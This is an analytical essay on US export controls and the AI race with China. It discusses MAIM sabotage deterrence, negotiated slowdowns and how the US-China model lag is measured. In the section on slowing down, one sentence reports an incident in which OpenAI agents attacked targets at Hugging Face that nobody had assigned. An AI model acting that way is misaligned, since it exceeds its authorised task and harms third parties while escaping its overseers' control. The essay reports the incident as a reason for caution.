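Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each side refrains from seeking dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja add that this sabotage is feasible, because the biggest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily and most laboratories have lax security.

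Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting the work on them. The better the chip controls work, the more China's position resembles Russia's. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the controls could put the United States in more danger as it gets close to AGI.

Critics doubt that anyone could tell when to strike. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly objects that rivals have no clear line they can monitor. AI takes over research gradually, and even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do. A government could demand inspections under threat of attack, but it would need the inspections to know when the threat applied. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers,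 2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the three proposers admit. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress with near-paranoia and might start a war by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that thousands of AIs doing research without human help would be a clear enough line, and that most projections give rivals months or years to react. They also point out that deterrence can work without an exact line. No country has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid, although Washington has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response.

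The other main criticism is that sabotage delays a project without ending it. The MIRI essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium-enrichment machines in Iran but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage spoiled a training run, the laboratory could restart it from an earlier saved copy. In war games based on such scenarios, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either.

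This criticism also applies to a leading country that tried to sabotage the second. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, destroying 11% of China's chips would set it back about two and a half weeks, and destroying 90% about eleven months. Export controls would make the damage last longer, because China couldn't easily buy replacements. But the United States would have to attack repeatedly, and Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

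Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Those efforts suggest that a strong country can hold back a weaker one for years. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

### What an agreement would cost

An agreement might keep China from building AGI and avoid all of these dangers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Anthropic also thinks talks on AI safety will go best if the lead is large.

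Cooperation with China on AI may require lifting the controls. A syndicated news report republished by NDTV quotes Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that if the United States wanted cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. The controls would then help to prevent Chinese AGI only if Washington were willing to give them up in return for cooperation.

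China would also be unlikely to renounce AGI while the United States kept it. A treaty barring both countries from building AGI seems more plausible, but then the United States wouldn't be first. Such a treaty would be easier to negotiate before anyone had AGI.

RAND researchers have proposed less ambitious arrangements. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to protect their own societies against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race driven by belief in an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" is itself a serious danger. It recommends preparing to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, which assumes the rival will have it.

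### Using the lead to slow down

A lead could be worth having even if it never stopped China from reaching artificial general intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes using the extra time to make AI safer. Amodei worries that AI is improving faster than anyone can learn to control it, and cites the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

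Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, and let them work inside the company. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Until they succeeded, the Americans could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

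If China keeps up its pace, American laboratories with a seven-month lead could stop for at most seven months, or work at half speed for fourteen, before China caught up. Either way, they would gain seven extra months for safety work. To gain a year or two, they would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is the range in Anthropic's 2028 paper.

Even modest delays would use up a good part of the current lead. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If every American laboratory did the same, the delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Three consecutive 90-day waits would last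 longer than the seven-month lead.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because China would not keep up its pace. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down too if American models improved more slowly, because they would have less to copy. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), thinks Washington would also have to make a serious effort to get China to hold back.

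Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that as long as nobody in Washington can say how large a lead would be enough, nobody can say when it is safe to slow down. Qian thinks people there still feel threatened partly because they count Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but power can't replace missing chips. People also point to Chinese researchers going home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian warns that if Washington treats every sign of Chinese strength as a reason to widen the lead first, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

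Amodei's "year or two" is a partial answer, because it links the size of the lead to the time that safety work needs. But nobody knows how much time that is, and because Amodei wants the largest possible lead, he sets no point at which the Americans would have to start using it for safety work. Trump has rejected a slowdown anyway. If his successors do too, any time the controls gain for safety work could go unused.

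### Whether China is trying to reach AGI

The Chinese government may not be trying to reach AGI. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services. Their AI Plus programme promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Robots and other machines that act in the physical world are a major priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a key target of a new $138 billion national investment fund.

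China's lower spending fits this account, although it may also reflect a lack of money and chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four biggest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts being a year or two behind in AI models for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry. In the meantime, it tries to get more out of weaker models by putting them into robots, drones and weapons sooner than the Americans do. On this account, Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would worry far more about being two years late.

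Leading Chinese companies, however, are trying to achieve AGI. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about this goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in 2025 that it was the company's main objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's destination. Such statements also help attract investors and researchers, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have used scarce chips to build models close to the best in the world. A company interested only in adoption could have avoided this by using someone else's models.

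Both accounts can be true, since a government can promote robots while its companies pursue AGI. How much Beijing wants AGI affects what the controls can be credited with preventing. If neither Beijing nor the companies were trying to build AGI, China's failure to build it would not show that the controls had worked. In that case, the controls would mainly limit how widely China could use AI, because running models for factories and hospitals also takes chips.

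The controls have their greatest effect if only Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, because each company must rely on its own limited money and chips, while American laboratories have far more of both. The controls can then delay Chinese AGI considerably, though Chan thinks they are unlikely to halt China's progress in the long run.

Beijing's priorities also affect premise 7. A government that cares more about factories than about AGI might give up AGI in a treaty for fairly little in return, and would have less reason to risk a war over an American lead. But an American attempt to use AGI against China could easily change those priorities. Beijing could then let in the H200s it has been turning away, pool the country's chips in one project and direct its spies to target American models, which would leave the United States less time to stop China from reaching AGI.

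## What the gap between US and Chinese models shows

Since 2023 the best American models have stayed ahead of the best Chinese ones by about seven months on average. It is much harder to tell whether export controls produced this lead, because nobody can observe how Chinese models would have performed if China had bought all the chips it wanted. No measurement of today's models can confirm that the controls will keep China from reaching AGI either, since a country that always trails by seven months would still reach it seven months after the leader.

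Anyone who thought in October 2022 that a chip shortage would soon leave Chinese models years behind was wrong.

### How researchers measure the lag

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model from how long Chinese models will take to match today's best American one. Published figures nearly always measure the first lag, because the second requires a forecast. The two can differ a lot. In July 2026, scaling01 put Moonshot's new Kimi K3 about five months behind, but projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until 11 months after its April release.

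Epoch AI estimates the lag by finding when American models passed a Chinese model's score. Like Ho and colleagues, it uses an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025. American models had passed that score by mid-April 2025, so V3.2 was about eight months behind. Since 2023 the lag has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI puts the margin of error for V3.2's score at about 141 to 147 and says the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the six-point range in the score means a range of about five months in the lag.

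The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a similar method. On the scale in CAISI (2026), a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 12 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

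The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7% in March 2026, based on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on research firm Artificial Analysis's index.

| Date | What was measured | Gap |
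|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Best models on an index of general ability | 7 months on average |
| March 2026 | Votes by users | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on the US government's tests | 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests that DeepSeek reported | 2 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on an index of everyday agent and coding work | 1.5 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on an index of general ability | 5 months |
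| November 2026 | Best models on the everyday-work index, with new tests | 65 against 47 |

### Why the measurements disagree

Chinese models are closer to US models on tests whose questions are public. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

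CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit this. On three sets of mathematics competition problems, it scored 96 or 97%, within four points of GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. But the gap in mathematics was smaller partly because the tests were so easy for both models that neither had much room to pull ahead.

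The measured gap can change with the choice of tests. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index and moved 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind, at 46 against 58. That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not become any worse, and it scored highest on one of the nine tests. Moonshot had not yet released its weights. If Artificial Analysis kept the same tests afterward, the later scores of 65 and 47 are more informative, because the American score would have risen seven points in a month and the Chinese score one.

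Researchers can't avoid the problem by sticking to one set of tests, because each benchmark is useful only for models from a particular period, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. A test hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given every model of 2023 a score near zero.

Stanford's 2.7% is the least useful of these figures. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage comes from dividing 39 by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage would fall to 1.6% even though voters' preferences had not changed.

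Votes also seem to have stopped reflecting progress. According to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the gap in late November was 39 points again, at 1,527 to 1,488. Claude Opus 4.6 still had the same 1,503 points as when it led in March, and Claude Fable 5.2, released nine months after it, had 1,502. If voters can't tell those two models apart, their votes can hardly measure how far China is behind.

The gap also depends on the skill. Kimi K3 beat every American model in Arena's votes on web page design, which helped inspire Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American testing institutes tested K3's hacking ability for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to turn a known software flaw into an attack, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times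 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The test designers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what customers can get them to do.

Test results from China make it hard to accept the conclusion of some American commentators that China had drawn level. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes one of them, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report on K3 was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports the November results from SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator with no obvious reason to favor American companies. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.6, and the best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, scored 61.5.

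Private tests deserve the most weight because a laboratory can't train for questions it hasn't seen. They suggest that Chinese models were closer to eight months than two behind US models in 2026. A fair estimate of the lag is six to eight months, give or take several months.

### A lag in months can hide a growing gap

The lag may have shrunk during 2026. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI found in May that these models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

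But those four months were worth 8 points on Epoch's index, which would have taken nearly seven months at the earlier pace of 14 points a year. The leaders had evidently sped up, so a Chinese laboratory could be fewer months behind but just as far behind in ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in his review *On Kimi K3*. He writes that there are fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", and estimates a lag of about six months.

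Scores also don't show how much computing power a model used to get them. K3's published results come from its highest effort setting, at which it typically writes far more text than American models do in similar tests. A shortage of chips could therefore hurt China without showing up in the lag. AI Frontiers noted that after releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access for paying developers, presumably because it had too few chips to serve them all. However, CAISI found that another Chinese model, V4 Pro, was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

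### Four readings of a seven-month lag

The effect of the controls on the lag is hard to measure. Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after the first rules in October 2022. Even with earlier data, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT appeared only weeks after those rules and almost everything about the industry has changed since. Comparing China with another country doesn't work well either, because no other country has China's researchers and market but unrestricted access to chips.

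Europe's experience suggests that access to chips is not enough to build a leading model. French companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet Mistral, the leading French laboratory, released a model in May 2025 that scored about 135 on Epoch's index, four points below DeepSeek's R1, released that January. Scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

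With no comparison to settle the matter, people can interpret the seven-month lag in at least four ways. Supporters of the controls can call it a success, because China has excellent engineers and plenty of electricity and might otherwise have caught up. This assumes there would be no lag without the controls, but American companies had a head start and much more money, so some of it would probably exist anyway.

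Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. At the recent pace of progress, even 16 times as much compute gives a lead of only about 13 months, so critics are mistaken to call the export controls a failure because such strict controls haven't put China years behind. In July 2025, AI Frontiers found Chinese and American models fairly evenly matched on benchmarks and took this as a sign that the chip bans had little effect on model quality. The seven-month lag is shorter than the chip shortage would predict, but distillation could explain the difference.

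It may also be too early to tell, because Chinese laboratories have never had to train models with the controls fully in force. They could buy the H800 until October 2023, and they rented Nvidia's best chips abroad until November 2026. AI Frontiers said American companies' larger clusters might widen the gap "over the next year or two", but that the trend of the previous three years suggested the opposite. A year later, most measurements showed the lag unchanged or shorter. The scores from November 2026 may show that the gap is starting to widen, or they may reflect a few weeks of good American releases.

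The last possible explanation for the lag is that Chinese companies have less money, not that they lack chips. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese ones did, though Stanford's researchers warn that this probably understates Chinese spending because much of it comes through state funds. A laboratory with so much less money would trail even if it could buy any chip. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek disagreed in 2024, saying that "money has never been the problem for us". The effects of money and chips are also hard to separate, since few investors will pay for a data centre that can't get processors.

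Mismanagement could also explain part of the gap. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in data centres that state companies run badly. If the true share is even half that, China could have had noticeably more computing power without importing more chips.

### When a reading stops being evidence

Any of these interpretations can be made to fit the past, so none can usefully guide policy unless it includes a prediction about the future that could turn out to be wrong.

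If the controls work, the lag should grow when China loses access to chips, shrink when it regains access, and grow most at the laboratories that lose the most access. If the controls have failed, the lag should stay about the same when access tightens, because Chinese engineers find other ways to improve their models. Anyone who thinks it is too early to tell needs to say when it will be possible to tell. If Washington enforces the new rule on rented chips throughout 2027 and Chinese models are still six months behind in the middle of 2028, it will no longer be reasonable to say that it is too early.

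If money explains the gap, rich Chinese companies should keep up and poor ones should fall behind, whatever happens to their chip supply. China has both kinds of company, so this can be checked. Tencent and Alibaba have large profits from other businesses, while Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu lose money and need to keep releasing new models to raise more.

There is a simple way to express how much an observation should change anyone's mind:

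new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true) / (chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose someone thinks a lag of ten months or more at the end of 2027 is 60% likely if chips matter a great deal and 20% likely if they don't. Seeing such a lag would then triple the odds that chips matter a great deal. A supporter who would call both a three-month lag ("it would have been zero") and a 12-month lag ("the controls are working") a success is treating each result as equally likely whether or not chips matter, so neither can change the odds. The same goes for a critic who would treat a short lag as proof that the controls failed and attribute a long one to American companies' defences or to Beijing.

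A claim can still be reasonable after one awkward result, but it stops being evidence for a policy when its supporters can't name any lag between Chinese and US models, at any date, that would count against it.

### The November 2026 rule as an experiment

The new limit on rented chips is the closest the controls have come to an experiment. Rented chips made up about a quarter of China's compute, and the rule could remove most of them within months. Earlier rules mostly blocked future purchases without reducing existing supplies.

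However, the national lag is a poor measure of the result. By the usual formula, losing every rented chip would lengthen the lag by less than six weeks. Two indexes differ by far more than that on K3, so nobody could detect the change.

Comparing laboratories should work better, because they depend on rented chips to very different degrees. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites the consultant Paul Triolo, who says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on data centres abroad, while others mix Nvidia and Chinese chips. ("SI" is Washington's new official term for AI.) Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, which Moonshot seems to lack. If Moonshot slowed sharply in 2027 and DeepSeek did not, the loss of rented chips would be the natural explanation. Faster American progress would not explain the difference,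 because it would leave both laboratories further behind.

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person who knows Moonshot's operations said the usual six months between its major releases could become 12 or more if the company lost all its computing power abroad. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would have been due around January 2027. The same person now expects it around the middle of 2027. That delay of five or six months is close to what the formula gives for a company that loses three-quarters of its compute.

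Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a less clear case. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but missed the date. The rule took effect only on November 19, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February to comply, so the rule can hardly have caused much of a delay that had already begun. One of the people who described the delay blamed it partly on American defences against distillation, and expected the rule to push the release back further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

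The large companies also expect problems. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said that updates to its Hunyuan models will come late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These statements weaken the case that money explains the gap, since both companies can afford far more chips than they can get. But a company that wants sympathy from its shareholders or its government has a reason to blame Washington, so the statements may not be reliable.

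Forecasts of the overall effect are vaguer. Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if several pressures acted together, but named no source for the figure. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the shift to Chinese chips could make China's industry less vulnerable later. In a summer 2026 interview with Froman, Chris McGuire predicted that the American lead would be larger a year later.

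### What else changed at the same time

The rule's effect is hard to isolate because several things changed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their defences against distillation only weeks before the rule. Chan suggests separating the effects by looking at which releases are delayed. Distillation mostly helps with the later stages of training, so better defences should delay the smaller updates between major releases. A chip shortage should instead delay the major releases, because they depend on the large first stage of training. If Moonshot keeps issuing small improvements in 2027 but K4 is delayed, a chip shortage is probably the cause.

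Even this test could give an unclear result. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI has become harder to get. And a smaller lab that misses one release for lack of data may fail to raise money for the next, which would leave it short of chips too.

American progress has also sped up, which would lengthen the lag even if the rule had no effect on China. Researchers can allow for this by also tracking how many points Chinese models gain in a year, which doesn't depend on American progress.

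Beijing could change the gap by itself. It has kept out the H200s that Washington agreed to license, but Hindustan Times reports that many of them are in Hong Kong and could trickle across the border. If China let them in, the export rule might appear to have failed even though it had forced Beijing to drop its policy of keeping them out. Middlemen might also rent out chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Chinese laboratories would then lose little, and a short lag behind US models would show only that they had got around the rule.

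### What to look for by the end of 2027

Scaling01's July projections extend the trend from before the rule, so they give a rough idea of what would have happened without it. On Epoch's index, Chinese models would match the estimated score of Mythos Preview around March 7, 2027, and probably between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. On Artificial Analysis's index, as it stood before October, they would overtake American models in late 2027. These projections are weak evidence because they extrapolate from only a few releases.

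The thresholds in the table are judgements. Each row assumes that Washington enforces the rule.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Suggests that chips hold China back | Suggests that they matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private tests | Ten months or more | Six months or less |
| A Chinese model matches Mythos Preview | After mid-June 2027 | By early March 2027 |
| Moonshot compared with laboratories that own their chips | Moonshot falls behind them | No clear difference |
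| Kimi K4 | Mid-2027 or later | Early 2027, at full size |
| Models trained entirely on Chinese chips | None near the frontier | One within about six months of it |
| Rich Chinese companies | Slow down despite having money | Keep up while poorer ones fall behind |

The fifth row may matter most in the long run. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan regards models trained wholly on Chinese chips as the real benchmark from now on. A strong model of this kind would show that China can make progress without American hardware, even if it had fallen further behind the US in the meantime.

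Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month US lead in 2028 is easier to disprove than most. Starting from seven months in December 2026, the lag could reach 20 months by the end of 2027 only if Chinese progress stopped completely, and even then it would reach 24 no earlier than May 2028. A lag of 12 months by the end of 2027 is more realistic. For that to happen, Chinese laboratories would have to make only as much progress in those 13 months as American ones had made in eight.

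Anthropic's forecast depended on four policies. By December 2026 two were at least partly in place, since Washington had restricted access to rented chips and the companies had blocked much of the distillation. The other two were a crackdown on smuggling and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. If the first two hold through 2027 and Chinese models are still only six or seven months behind at the end of that year, Anthropic could argue that the other two were missing. But it would still have to explain why the two policies that should act fastest had not widened the US lead.
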